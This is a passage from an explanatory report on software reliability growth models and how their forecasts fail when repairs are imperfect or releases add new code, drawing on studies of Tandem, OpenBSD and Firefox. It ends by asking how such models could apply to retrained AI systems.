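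Suppose an analyst fits the Goel–Okumoto model, which shares Jelinski–Moranda's assumption of equal faults, after those first ten years. If the failures have arrived exactly as expected, the model estimates a total of 77 faults, which leaves about 30, but 954 actually remain. Its estimate of the current failure rate is fairly accurate, at 2.8 a year against a true 3.2. Its forecast is much worse, with 0.4 failures a year predicted after 20 more years of use against a true rate of 2.0.

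The model is too optimistic because removing the large faults early makes the failure rate drop steeply. The model assumes that all faults are equally large, so a steep drop implies that the program started with few faults and has lost most of them. In fact, the imaginary program has lost a few large faults and still has hundreds of small ones. More testing eventually corrects the estimate, but the manager needs the forecast before then.

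A controlled experiment also found large differences between faults. Testers normally see each fault's first failure only once, which gives little information about how often the fault would cause failures. *Software reliability* reports an experiment that used repeated runs with independently generated inputs to estimate each fault's failure rate. The rates varied so widely that, according to the report, they invalidated many of the popular models. The times between failures were very nearly exponentially distributed, as most growth models assume. The logarithm of the failure rate fell almost linearly as faults were corrected, which matches the Musa–Okumoto logarithmic model. This result supports that model but isn't enough to make it the right choice for every program.

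### Repairs that fail or add faults

Everything so far has assumed perfect repairs, but Littlewood says programmers commonly introduce new faults when they try to fix old ones. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin and colleagues (2011) sampled fixes for bugs found after release in large operating systems, including Linux, FreeBSD and OpenSolaris, and found that between 14.8% and 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect.

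Cobb and Mills go further, saying that Adams traced most of the failures in the nine IBM products to earlier attempts to fix something else. Yin's figures are the safer guide, because Cobb and Mills give no percentage and had a reason to stress the harm done by debugging. They were promoting Cleanroom engineering, in which programmers check code by logical argument and leave running it to separate testers.

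Imperfect-debugging models allow for such mistakes. In a simple version, each failure leads on average to the net removal of p faults. A repair that leaves the fault in place counts as zero, and so does one that removes a fault but adds another. If all faults are equal, the expected intensity is

λ(t) = Nφe^(−pφt)

where N is the initial number of faults and φ is the failure rate of each. With N = 100, φ = 0.1 an hour and perfect repairs, it takes 30 hours to go from 10 failures an hour to 0.5. With p = 0.8, it takes 37 hours, and the total number of failures to expect rises from 100 to 125. If p is zero, the program never improves, and if repairs add more faults than they remove, the failure rate rises.

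However, the analyst cannot estimate p from this curve, because a program with 125 faults, each with a rate of 0.08 an hour and each repaired perfectly, has exactly the same expected intensity. A steady proportion of bad repairs need not make an ordinary model's forecasts of the failure rate less accurate, since the model's other parameters adjust for it. But the fitted N is then not a count of the faults in the program.

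Bad repairs do more damage when their effects are uneven, because a new fault may cause failures much more often than the one it replaces. This is especially likely late in debugging, when most of the original faults that caused frequent failures have gone. The average fault in Adams's table causes a failure about once in 118 years of use, so adding one cancels the benefit of removing about 42 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years. If new faults resemble the old ones, repairing a 5,000-year fault makes the program worse on average whenever the chance of adding a fault is above 2.4%. Adams advised typical users of well-used software to install the fixes for most defects only after those defects had caused them trouble.

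A single bad repair can also make the failure rate jump, and of the models described earlier only Littlewood–Verrall allows for that.

### What the forecasts are good for

Musa and other practitioners defend growth models as planning tools. In Musa and Ackerman's worked example, the forecast of remaining test time could have been off by a few hours without ruining the plan, and the team could update it after each failure.

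Musa also wanted to use measured reliability to control changes to software in service. As Abdel-Ghaly describes the proposal, changes usually make a program less reliable, so a team could set a reliability target and use it to decide when to allow changes, and perhaps how large they may be. This requires a good estimate of the current failure rate rather than a long-term forecast, and growth models are better at estimating the current rate. In the imaginary program with Adams's faults, that estimate was 12% too low, while the forecast for 20 years later was too low by a factor of more than four.

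Littlewood, who did much to expose the models' failures, partly agrees with the practitioners. In his 2005 talk he says that no growth model can be trusted in advance, but that analysts can generally get trustworthy results by checking and correcting the forecasts, at least where the requirements are modest. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* also says that growth models can be accurate given a reasonable amount of failure data from representative use, but that this is little help to people who need a prediction before the software is in operation.

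Littlewood estimates that to claim an average of x hours between failures, a team will typically need tens or hundreds of times x hours of testing. A claim of 50 hours between crashes for a word processor could take 5,000 hours, which 100 machines could complete in a little over two days. Very low failure rates would take too long to demonstrate. The National Research Council points out that many developers work until their software passes every automated test, which may leave no failures to fit a model to. Growth models are most useful for a project that has a moderate reliability target and produces dozens of failures under realistic use. Even then, the manager should compare several models, track their accuracy from the first forecasts onwards, and distrust any forecast that reaches far beyond the testing already done.

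## Why do the forecasts fail when a release adds new code?

Growth models describe a program whose faults are removed over time and which gains new ones only from bad repairs. But a release with new features usually adds faults. It can also break code that used to work, change how people use the program, or attract more users, and each of these affects the failure record differently.

### The effect of one release

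The 100-fault program from the earlier example makes the effect of new faults easy to calculate. Each fault causes failures at a rate of 0.1 an hour, and programmers remove it at its first failure. After 30 hours of use, about five faults remain and the failure intensity has fallen from 10 an hour to 0.5. Suppose the developers then release a version with 40 new faults of the same size. The intensity jumps by 40 × 0.1 = 4, to 4.5 an hour, and the time needed to bring it back to 0.5 is

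Δτ = ln(4.5/0.5) / 0.1 = 22 hours

A manager who fitted the basic model just before the release would have forecast about five failures in the next 30 hours. With the new code, the expected number is 43.

New code raises the failure rate by a larger percentage than it raises the number of faults, because some faults cause failures more often than others. The old code has already lost most of the faults that cause frequent failures, while the new code still has all of its own. In the imaginary program with 1,000 faults in Adams's proportions, about 809 faults remain after 100 years of use, and the failure rate is 1.0 a year. If a release then adds 50 faults in the same proportions, the number of faults rises by 6% but the failure rate rises by 42%.

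### Releases at regular intervals

Now suppose that the 100-fault program gets a release with 40 new faults every 15 hours. The figures that follow are calculated from these invented assumptions and do not come from a real project. Let P be the failure intensity just after a release. Over the next 15 hours it falls to P·e^(−1.5), or 0.223P, and then the next release adds 4. Once the program has settled into a steady cycle, every peak is the same height, so

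P = 0.223P + 4

This gives P = 4/0.777 = 5.15 failures an hour just after each release, and 1.15 an hour just before the next one. The program gets close to this cycle quickly, with first three peaks of 4.50, 5.00 and 5.12.

The average intensity is simpler still. In a steady cycle, the program must lose as many faults between releases as each release adds, which is 40. Programmers remove a fault at its first failure, so there are 40 failures every 15 hours, and the average is

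40/15 = 2.7 failures an hour

Adding up the area under the curve gives the same answer, (5.15 − 1.15)/(0.1 × 15) = 2.7.

The average failure intensity doesn't depend on how often each fault causes failures. If each fault caused only 0.01 failures an hour, the average would still settle at 2.7, but it would take much longer to get there, and the program would then contain about 270 faults at a time instead of 27. Release frequency alone doesn't change the average either. Eight new faults every three hours, which keep the intensity between 2.3 and 3.1, give the same average as 40 every 15 hours.

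Reliability growth depends on how many faults developers add per hour of use. If that rate averages a, the expected number of faults in the program changes at the rate a − λ, where λ is the failure intensity. When all faults are the same size, reliability grows as long as λ is above a and stops growing when the two are equal. With five new faults every 15 hours instead of 40, the average failure intensity would settle at 0.33 an hour, so a program that started at 0.5 would continue to improve. The manager could also lower the average by allowing more testing hours for the same amount of new code.

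An analyst who fits a growth model to this program has two obvious choices of data, and both give bad forecasts. Suppose the releases came at hours 30, 45, 60 and 75, it is now hour 90, and the failures have arrived exactly as expected. A curve fitted only to the failures since the last release correctly implies that 11 or 12 faults remain, and it forecasts nine failures in the next 15 hours. But if the next release arrives on schedule, there will be 40.

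If the analyst instead fits the Goel–Okumoto model to all 249 failures since hour 0 and ignores the releases, the model estimates a total of 484 faults, of which 236 remain. Because the releases kept adding faults, the failure record looks like that of a much larger program that is improving slowly. The model forecasts 27 failures in the next 15 hours, which is too low if the developers continue to add code and three times too high if they stop.

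Small, steady additions of code do less damage to short forecasts. Wood points out that the fitted parameters partly allow for new code, because analysts estimate them from the failures that actually occur. This may help explain why *A Method for Selecting Software Reliability Growth Model*, which applies growth models to open-source software, describes many of them as fairly robust even when projects violate their assumptions. But if developers keep adding faults at a steady rate, the failure rate levels off above zero. If they add one fault per hour of use, for example, it levels off at one failure an hour, whereas the basic model forecasts a continued fall to zero.

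Many teams now add code throughout development. Van Driel, Bikker and Tijink (2020), in *System Software Reliability*, contrast the usual assumption that development has finished with the practice of releasing software every two weeks. In such projects, testers find new bugs partly because they keep testing and partly because developers keep adding features. Van Driel et al. analysed about 10,000 problem reports from eight projects still in development. They show curves for four of the projects, of which two were approaching maturity and two showed no sign of it. They counted reports per two-week period and assumed that testing effort was about the same in each, so changes in effort may account for some of the difference between projects.

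### Failures from old code

A release can raise the failure intensity even if every new line is correct, for instance when new features change the operational profile. Suppose half of the word processor's 100 faults are in its editing functions and half are in its tables, and each fault causes 0.1 failures per hour spent on the feature that contains it. If people spend 90% of their time editing and 10% on tables, about three editing faults and 37 table faults remain after 30 hours, and the failure intensity is 0.67 failures an hour.

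The developers then add a set of templates, and people start to spend half their time on tables. The failure intensity triples to 2.0 an hour, although the templates contain no faults. If people had instead stopped using tables altogether because of the release, the intensity would have halved to 0.34. An analyst cannot tell from the amount of new code whether the failure intensity will rise or fall.

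Wood describes a related problem at Tandem. After testers have repeated the same tests many times, programmers have fixed the faults those tests can reveal. The failures customers reported tended to come from configurations that were hard to reproduce in testing, such as a very large system running continuously for months. A release that encourages unusual uses will therefore tend to lead people to use the least tested parts of the program.

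New code can also make old code faulty. Suppose the word processor's printing routine has room for only 99 footnotes, which is harmless as long as the editor allows no more than 99. When a release removes the editor's limit, the printing routine becomes faulty, although nobody has changed it. This looks the same in the failure record as a fault in new code. But an analyst who predicts new faults from the number of new lines may miss it, because even a one-line change can affect code elsewhere.

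Wood says that this may have happened at Tandem, and that it is very difficult to determine when a programmer made a particular error. Tandem therefore recorded each fault against the release in which someone found it. Wood expected the miscounts roughly to cancel, since each release's count includes some older faults but misses some of its own that are found in later releases. That is reasonable for a total, but we cannot tell from the records how many of a release's faults came from its new code.

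### More users and more failures

The number of reported failures can rise even when the program is as reliable as before. If the failure rate per hour of use halves every month while the number of users doubles, the number of failures per week stays the same. A growth model fitted to the weekly counts would show no improvement. Just after a release, the model can overestimate reliability because the few people who have installed the new version report few failures. Dividing failures by hours of use solves both problems, but developers often don't know how many hours their customers use a product.

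Changing numbers of users may explain a result from Li, Shaw and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical evaluation of defect projection models for widely-deployed production software systems*. They studied the defects that users reported in 22 releases of four systems: a commercial operating system, a commercial middleware product, the open-source operating system OpenBSD and the open-source middleware Tomcat. (Middleware is software that connects applications with the systems beneath them.) The Weibull model fitted best in 16 of the 22 releases. In Wood's notation, its expected number of defects by time t is

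μ(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt^c))

where a is the total number of defects. When c is 1, this is the Goel–Okumoto curve. When c is greater than 1, the rate of new defects first rises and then falls, as one would expect if people adopt a release gradually.

At Tandem, by contrast, the Weibull model gave the same parameters as Goel–Okumoto for the one release where Wood reports the comparison. Wood measured processor hours in testing, so customer growth could not distort the curve. The difference between the two studies fits the adoption explanation but doesn't establish it, because the Weibull model's extra parameter, c, lets it fit many records better, whatever the cause.

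Fitting a finished release well is different from forecasting a new one, because on release day there are no failures yet from which to estimate the new release's a, b and c. Li and colleagues also evaluated extrapolating the model's parameters with moving averages and exponential smoothing, a weighted average that favors recent values. Both methods combine past values, so they can work only to the extent that the next release resembles earlier ones.

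### Four releases at Tandem

Wood tested forecasts directly on real releases, using data on a selection of products from four major releases, gathered over about four years. For each release, he fitted the Goel–Okumoto model to the number of faults found in each week of testing, measuring exposure in processor hours and counting only faults in the two most serious of four categories. He then compared the number of remaining faults the model predicted with the number found in the first year after release. He scaled all the counts so that the number of faults found in testing Release 1 equaled 100.

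| Release | Faults found in testing | Predicted to remain | Found in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 combined | 181 | 33 | 28 |

The forecast for Release 2 was eight times too high, partly because Release 2 was a preliminary version that very few customers used. Its low number of failures is therefore weak evidence of how many faults it contained.

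The other difficulty was that Release 3 was largely the same program as Release 2, with some new functions and performance improvements, and testing of the two overlapped. When Wood put their records together, the number of faults found was levelling off until about 9,700 hours, then began rising faster again when the new functions entered testing. He fitted one curve to the failures before that point and another to those after it. He then shifted the failure times to where they would probably have been if all the code had been present from the start. The combined forecast was 33 remaining faults, against 28 found.

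The close agreement in most rows is less impressive than it looks. Wood says he changed the method during testing, when differences between the releases were already evident, rather than with hindsight. But he also writes that he examined Release 2 in detail because its forecast had been much too high. For Release 4 he also added test hours from groups that were working on other products but reporting many of the faults.

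The estimation method also affected Wood's forecasts. The table uses least squares, which he preferred partly because it agreed slightly better with the field results. Maximum likelihood would have predicted 22, 68, 17 and 20 remaining faults for the four releases, which is further from the field results for Releases 1, 2 and 4 and equally far for Release 3. Its 90% range for Release 4 was 9 to 64 remaining faults.

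The forecasts also took a long time to settle. With 71% of Release 3's testing hours complete, the model predicted 109 remaining faults, but by the end of testing it predicted 23. Wood found that estimates usually became stable after about 60% of the calendar time for testing. That is still early enough to help a manager decide whether to ship, but the wait began again with each release. Wood made each forecast using test failures from the same release, so the Tandem forecasts do not show that a model fitted to one release can predict the next. He concluded that no single method seemed able to capture all the variation between releases.

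### Old and new code in OpenBSD

To find out how many faults come from old code and how many from new, researchers have to trace each fault to the version that introduced it. The best examples come from studies of vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker can exploit. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla questioned whether finding and repairing vulnerabilities improves software much. His data could not rule out that people find them in a given piece of software at a constant rate over long periods. If they do, the basic premise of growth models would fail for vulnerabilities even in code that nobody was extending.

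Ozment and Schechter tested this claim in *Milk or Wine* using OpenBSD, whose developers have long prioritized security and release a new version about every six months. They collected 140 vulnerabilities from the seven and a half years beginning with version 2.3 in May 1998, and searched earlier source code by hand to find when each had entered the program. They thought Rescorla's data did not reliably record when a vulnerability first appeared.

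Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already in version 2.3. At least 61% of the lines in the last of the 15 versions had not changed since version 2.3, so the old code had about the share of vulnerabilities that its size would suggest. Half of the old vulnerabilities reported during the study took more than two and a half years to find.

The old code did improve. Reports of its vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The following table, calculated from Ozment and Schechter's counts, covers the whole system. It groups the vulnerabilities by the release that was current when someone reported or repaired them, and omits the middle release so that the two periods are about equally long.

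| Where the vulnerability was | First seven releases | Last seven releases |
|---|---|---|
| Code from version 2.3 or earlier | 55 | 29 |
| Code added or changed later | 18 | 31 |
| Total | 73 | 60 |

The number in old code nearly halved, but a rise in newer code cancelled half of that improvement. The total fell from 73 to 60, a drop small enough to be chance. An analyst who looked only at the total might conclude that repairs were achieving little, and looking only at the old code would make them too optimistic about the whole system.

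Even on the old code, only one of the seven growth models that Ozment and Schechter tried, the Musa–Okumoto logarithmic model, both fitted the data acceptably and predicted the next report well enough. According to this model, the rate of reports fell from one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. They also used it to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities, but that figure is hard to interpret because the model sets no limit on the total number.

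The results also depend on whether related reports count as separate events. Someone who finds one badly written section may report several related vulnerabilities within days. Ozment and Schechter combined such reports into one. Earlier, Ozment (2005) applied seven models to 54 months of data on OpenBSD 2.2 in *Software Security Growth Modeling*, and the models passed his tests only when he left out the dependent reports. A release that adds one poor component can produce such a cluster of reports.

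Another weakness is that vulnerability reports don't include how many people were searching, how skilled they were or how long they spent, all of which affect the number of vulnerabilities reported. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing vulnerability fixes to Mozilla's code changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This may be because more people find and fix more vulnerabilities, or because more vulnerabilities require more people to fix them. A falling count could therefore reflect less work, better code or both.

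Ozment and Schechter found no statistically significant relation between the amount of new or changed code in a version and the number of vulnerabilities reported in that code within four years. Version 2.4 had about 0.4 million new or changed lines, in which people found 14 vulnerabilities by the end of the study, while version 2.9 had 2.2 million such lines and only four vulnerabilities. However, they compared only eight versions, and the correlation of 0.53 was in the expected direction, so the study leaves open whether size matters. Some line counts were also too high, because the method treated the contents of a renamed and slightly edited file as new.

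Five of the vulnerabilities in version 2.4 were in two new security components. Attackers and researchers have particular reason to search security code, so the high count there may come from closer searching as well as from more faults.

### Firefox and rapid releases

For most of the 2010s, the web browser Firefox had a new release every six weeks, compared with every six months for OpenBSD. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues traced 1,630 vulnerabilities in Firefox releases from 2011 to 2020. They also extended the OpenBSD record to 2020, with 263 vulnerabilities.

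For each release, Shi and colleagues calculated the number of known vulnerabilities per million lines in the whole program, in the new code and in the code inherited from the previous release. In both products, the figure generally fell for the whole program but fluctuated for new code, with no clear improvement. They conclude that the products became more secure but that their developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

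Reliability growth continued because each release inherited most of its code, including most of its vulnerabilities, from the one before. Developers kept repairing this inherited code, and the new code was too small a part of the program to reverse the trend. OpenBSD 5.6 was an exception. Its vulnerability density rose slightly when nine vulnerabilities in new code coincided with six newly detected ones in inherited code.

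The rapid schedule itself may have done little harm. Clark and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, compared Firefox with and without rapid releases and found that the faster schedule did not necessarily lead to more vulnerabilities. The calculation for the 100-fault program gives a reason to expect this. If developers split the same amount of new code among more releases, and people use the program just as much, the average failure rate need not change.

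These results do not show that users met fewer failures. If a program doubles in size and has the same number of vulnerabilities, its vulnerability density halves. The newest releases also look better than they are, because people have had less time to search them. Half of Firefox's vulnerabilities remained for more than 308 days after the release that introduced them, long enough for seven more releases to appear.

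## Can the models be adapted to code that keeps changing?

Growth models adapted to changing code differ mainly in how soon they can produce a forecast. Some correct the failure record after new code has caused failures. Others estimate the number of new faults from the size of the change, so an analyst can use them before anyone runs the new version.

### Correcting the failure times

The shift in failure times that Wood used for Tandem Releases 2 and 3 comes from a 1987 textbook by Musa, Iannino and Okumoto.

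Wood describes the steps for the Goel–Okumoto model. The analyst first fits one curve to the failures before the new code arrived and another to the failures after it. N₁ and b₁ are the parameters of the first curve, b₂ is the rate for the second, and N₂ is the total number of failures to expect if the enlarged program had been in testing from the start. A failure at time t, before the addition, moves to

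τ = −(1/b₂) · ln(1 − (N₁/N₂)(1 − e^(−b₁t)))

which is the time by which the enlarged program would have had the same expected number of failures.

Suppose the 100-fault program receives 40 more faults at hour 30, so N₁ = 100, N₂ = 140 and both rates are 0.1 an hour. The smaller program should have had about 63 failures by hour 10. The larger one would have reached that number in 6 hours, so the analyst moves a failure at hour 10 to hour 6. The same adjustment shortens the first 30 hours to 11.4, so the analyst moves every failure after the addition 18.6 hours earlier to close the gap. A single curve fitted to the new times then describes the enlarged program.

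N₂ has to include the faults that programmers have already removed. Wood tells the analyst to subtract the earlier failures before fitting the second curve, which gives an N₂ of 45 in this example instead of 140. Unless the analyst adds the 95 earlier failures back, the formula requires the logarithm of a negative number for most of them.

The method requires the processor time of each failure, the date the new code was added, and enough failures after that date to estimate N₂ and b₂. It therefore can't make a forecast for a release on the day it comes out. It also needs a separate curve for each addition, and a team that adds code every two weeks may have only a handful of failures to fit each one.

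Moving the failure times seems to have had little effect on Wood's forecast of 33 remaining faults for the two Tandem releases combined. A Goel–Okumoto curve fitted by maximum likelihood to his published weekly counts, using only the failures after the new functions arrived, gives 32 remaining faults.

### Fitting a new curve after each change

Statisticians call a model whose parameters change at some date a change-point model. If T is the date of the change and R is the number of faults in the program just after it, the expected number of failures is

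m(t) = N₁(1 − e^(−b₁t)) up to time T

m(t) = m(T) + R(1 − e^(−b₂(t − T))) after time T

Some versions change only the rate and keep R equal to N₁ − m(T), the number of faults left at T. They can describe a new test method or a change in how the software is used, but not the introduction of new faults. If nobody recorded T, the analyst must estimate it too, and may then mistake a chance run of failures for a change in the program.

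Adding a second curve can't make the fit to past data worse, because the second curve could continue the first. The Tandem counts can be used to check whether it also improves the forecasts. The table shows forecasts from Goel–Okumoto curves fitted by maximum likelihood to the combined counts for Releases 2 and 3. These calculations are not Wood's.

| Time of forecast | One curve for the whole record | New curve after the change | Actual result |
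|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of the new functions (hour 9,712) | 28 faults in the remaining 5,613 hours of testing | No data yet | 67 |
| Hour 13,846 | 16 faults in the remaining 1,479 hours of testing | 18 | 7 |
| End of testing (hour 15,325) | 251 faults remaining | 32 remaining | 28 found in the first year |

At hour 13,846, testers had completed about three-quarters of the testing that followed the change. The two-curve model by then fitted the past much better than the single curve, making the observed failures about 300 times as probable, but its forecast was slightly worse. Its forecast became far better than the single curve's only when failures became much rarer in the last few weeks of testing. This is one change at one company, but it shows that a large improvement in fit can come well before any improvement in forecasting.

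Wood also compared nine models on Release 1, in which 134 faults were eventually found. By the end of testing, the Goel–Okumoto model predicted 133. Two models with extra parameters for testing effort predicted 213 and 111, and one that allowed for unequal faults predicted 462. Two other models with an extra parameter gave the same prediction as Goel–Okumoto. None of these parameters represented new code, but the comparison is a reason to be cautious about adding parameters.

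### Forecasting from the size of a release

Multi-release models treat the faults left over from one release as part of the next. To use such a model before the new version has failed, the analyst also needs an estimate of the new faults. The simplest estimate multiplies the amount of new or changed code, C, by an average number of faults per thousand lines, θ. If the old version had R faults at its release and people have since used it for t hours, the new version starts with

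R_new = R · e^(−bt) + θC

faults. The first term is the leftover faults and the second is the new ones. The expected number of failures in the next s hours is then R_new(1 − e^(−bs)).

For the 100-fault program, b is 0.1 per hour, and about five faults remain after 30 hours. If earlier releases averaged five faults per thousand new or changed lines, the density Musa and Ackerman use in an example, the model gives these forecasts for releases of different sizes.

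| New or changed lines | Expected new faults | Faults just after release | Failures in the next 15 hours | Hours of testing to get back to five faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| 8,000 | 40 | 45 | 35 | 22 |
| 12,000 | 60 | 65 | 50 | 26 |

A growth model without the second term would forecast about four failures in the next 15 hours, whatever the size of the release.

However, the forecast depends on an accurate θ. If past releases had between three and eight faults per thousand lines, the forecast for the 12,000-line release would range from 32 to 78 failures, and chance would widen that range further. The leftover term can also be badly wrong, as it was for the imaginary program with Adams's proportions.

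The two terms can't be estimated separately from failures after the release, because 5 old faults and 40 new ones produce the same expected record as 15 old and 30 new. To estimate θ properly, programmers have to trace each fault to the version that introduced it, which Wood found very difficult at Tandem. Using a single rate b is also a simplification, since new faults tend to cause failures more often than the old ones that remain.

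In *Software Reliability Growth Modeling for Agile Software Development*, Rawat, Goyal and Ram (2017) propose a model for frequent incremental releases that distinguishes permanent faults from transient ones. They implement it with both a non-homogeneous Poisson process and Musa's model, and compare the two. Such a comparison can show which implementation describes the data better, but it can show whether either would have predicted the next release only if the analyst withholds that release's failures when fitting the models.

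### When to stop testing

An estimate of the remaining faults can also help a manager decide when to release. The tutorial *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* explains a rule for fixed code that Siddhartha Dalal and C. L. Mallows worked out in 1988. Let f be the cost of another day of testing, including the cost of delaying the release, and let c be the extra cost of repairing a fault after release instead of before. If R faults remain and testers find each at a rate of b a day, another day of testing finds about bR faults and saves cbR. Testing is worthwhile while cbR exceeds f, so the team should stop when R falls to f/(cb).

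Nobody knows R, but if testers have found k faults in t days, the model's estimate is k/(e^(bt) − 1). The rule is therefore to stop as soon as

k / (e^(bt) − 1) ≤ f/(cb)

The tutorial applies this rule to a simulated program with 1,250 faults, in which finding a fault before release saves a fifth of the cost of a day's testing. The rule ends testing after 82 days, when testers have found 989 faults. An estimated 261 faults remain, which is also the true number. Close agreement is expected here because the simulated data followed the model's assumptions.

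New code makes further testing worthwhile again because it raises R. In the 100-fault program, suppose that finding a fault before release is worth two hours of testing. The team should then stop when 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5 faults remain, which happens at about hour 30. If 12,000 lines of new code arrive at that point, the estimated number of remaining faults rises to 65, and the team should test for another 26 hours. If 2,000 lines arrive instead, it should test for another 11 hours.

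In *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, Dalal and McIntosh (1994) developed a more complete framework for this problem. They say the common assumption that code is frozen is usually unwarranted, since code changes when developers deliver a system in stages or add fixes. They tried their method during the testing of a large system, while developers were adding a substantial amount of new code. A "stopping plot" showed how much more testing the system needed, and a "net benefit plot" tracked the gain from testing over time.

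The trial took place in real time, so the analysts had to make their estimates before they knew how testing would end. Testers found the plots useful, which is good evidence that the method is practical. To show that its forecasts are also accurate, researchers would need to compare them with later failures for several releases. Dalal and McIntosh published all the relevant data so that others could try different models.

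### Re-estimating only the parts that changed

If a release changes only the word processor's tables, the failure record for its editing functions may still be useful. The simplest component model fits a separate curve to each component and adds their failure intensities. After a change, the analyst keeps the curves for the unchanged components and replaces the others.

Wang and Tang, in *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability*, give an example with 136 failures in 91,208 seconds of processor time. A single curve for the whole program estimates a total of 142 failures, so about six remain. Separate curves for its two components estimate totals of 69 and 74, with about one failure remaining in the first and six in the second. If developers then replaced the second component with a new one that started at the beginning of the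 same curve, the separate curves would forecast about 75 further failures, while the old curve for the whole program would still forecast six.

Wang and Tang object to simply adding the curves, because this ignores how the components share the running time. They instead average over every possible division of the time between the two. For components with rates b₁ and b₂, the average is

M(τ) = (e^(−b₂τ) − e^(−b₁τ)) / ((b₁ − b₂)τ)

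and the expected number of failures by time τ is 143(1 − M(τ)), where 143 is the sum of 69 and 74.

At the end of the test, this formula gives 137 expected failures, while the simple sum and the single curve both give 136. These counts are too close to help much in choosing between the methods. Wang and Tang judge their method partly by how closely it matches the single curve, but that curve is also an estimate. They describe how to replace a component, but they don't check the resulting forecast against a real replacement.

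Component models need a record of which component caused each failure and how long each component ran. They also need a curve for the new component, which must come from separate testing or from similar components. In Wang and Tang's example of replacing a component, the interactions between components stay the same. That would exclude cases like the printing routine that became faulty when a release removed the editor's limit on footnotes.

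For software released every two weeks, van Driel, Bikker and colleagues (2020), in *Software Reliability for Agile Testing*, divide the program by feature instead. Each feature has its own Jelinski–Moranda model, which starts when developers finish the feature. If R_f faults remain in feature f and testers find each at a rate b_f per two-week period, the expected number of faults found in the next period is the sum over all features of

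R_f(1 − e^(−b_f))

Separate estimates for each feature would be very unreliable because each has only a few faults. Van Driel and colleagues therefore assume that the features' fault totals come from one common distribution and their rates from another, and estimate these distributions along with the individual values. If testers have found only two faults in a new feature, its estimate relies heavily on what earlier features were like. Using common distributions also prevents the infinite estimates that the ordinary model can produce. An earlier attempt to fit the Goel–Okumoto model to lighting-industry software failed to produce stable estimates in most cases.

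The method requires someone to assign each fault to a single feature. It also assumes constant test effort for each feature, and it doesn't explicitly cover faults in the connections between features. Van Driel and colleagues applied it to two sets of data:

- For a connected lighting product with 270 faults recorded over 40 two-week periods, they forecast 1.5 more faults in the next ten periods, with a standard deviation of 2.6.
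- For Firefox, they treated 15 development branches with 1,793 reported faults as features, and forecast about 15 more faults over ten periods.

Both forecasts assume that developers add no more features. Testers of the lighting product had found an average of nearly seven faults per period, although the rate had fallen by the end. Van Driel and colleagues note that the Firefox forecast is low because of this assumption, and that developers actually kept adding features and the number of faults grew.

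The common distributions could help fill this gap. If past features averaged 20 faults each and the team plans three more features, the analyst could add 60 faults to the forecast and use the variation among past features to judge the likely error. The number of features would then take the place of lines of code in the earlier formula.

Van Driel and colleagues also applied the method to the eight projects in *System Software Reliability*. Their forecasts for the next ten periods ranged from about one severe fault to 19. In both papers, they leave comparison with field failures to future work, so it is not yet clear whether the more stable estimates are more accurate.

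### Does the amount of changed code predict faults?

Any forecast based on release size needs a measure of change that predicts how many faults will arrive. The usual measure is code churn, the number of lines that developers add, modify or delete over a period. Some researchers also measure how often the same file changes, or how close to the release date the changes are made.

In *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, Graves, Karr and colleagues explicitly assume that developers keep adding faults as they change code. According to the National Research Council, their model calculates the expected number of faults in a module by adding up the contributions of all its past changes, with large or recent changes contributing most. Unlike a count of only the lines in the latest release, this total still reflects a large change made in the previous release.

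The Council reviews other studies in which churn was a useful predictor. Munson and Elbaum (1998) found that churn was among the measures most highly correlated with problem reports in a 300,000-line component of a 3,700-module system. Nagappan and Ball (2005) found that normalized measures of churn were statistically significant predictors of defect density in Windows Server 2003. But a statistically significant relation can still leave large errors in individual forecasts.

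Forecasting a later release is a harder test. Ostrand and colleagues (2004) predicted the number of faults in a system with several releases from each file's age, length and earlier faults, and whether it was new, changed or unchanged. The Council describes their model as highly accurate. Khoshgoftaar and colleagues (1996) used 16 measures of the code, none of them churn, to predict which modules would need many changed lines for bug fixes. They built their model on one release of a telecommunications system and applied it to the next, where it misclassified 21.0% of the modules.

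Many such studies aim to find the modules with the most faults, which is easier than predicting the failure rate of a whole release. A model that predicts half the true number of faults in every module still ranks the modules correctly, so testers can use it to decide where to look first, but its forecast for the release is too low by a factor of two.

Churn also doesn't measure what kind of code changed or who changed it. Schröter and colleagues (2006) found that in Eclipse, a programming tool, code using compiler packages had a 71% chance of failing, against 14% for code using graphical interface packages. Nagappan and colleagues (2008) found that measures of how Microsoft organized its developers were the best predictors of failures in Windows. A value of θ from past releases may therefore be wrong for the next release if a different team writes it or it changes a different part of the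 program.

The OpenBSD study by Ozment and Schechter illustrates how much θ can vary within one product. Forecasting the number of vulnerabilities in version 2.9 from their density in version 2.4's new code would have given about 77 instead of four. θ may vary less for ordinary faults, which are more common.

The Council does not assume that these results apply outside the settings researchers studied. A team that wants to use churn can test it on its own history by forecasting each past release from the ones before it, then comparing the errors with those of a simpler forecast, that the next release will bring the average number of new faults. If churn does no better, the extra parameter isn't improving the forecasts, however well it fits past data. The test is straightforward when a team can count changed lines, but retraining an AI model has no established equivalent of a changed line.

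## Which assumptions fail when an AI model is retrained?

To apply a growth model to an AI system, an analyst has to decide what counts as a repair. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest counting retraining, revised policies and tighter limits on what the system may do. The analyst could then keep the formulas used for debugging, but those formulas assume that a repair removes one fault and leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

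### No countable faults

A programmer who repairs the footnote crash can point to the lines that caused it. But if an AI assistant adds up expense claims wrongly whenever they include a refund, its answer comes from the combined effect of parameters that also help it write poems and code. Developers usually can't single out a few of those parameters as the error, so N, the initial number of faults in the Jelinski–Moranda model, has no obvious meaning for the assistant.

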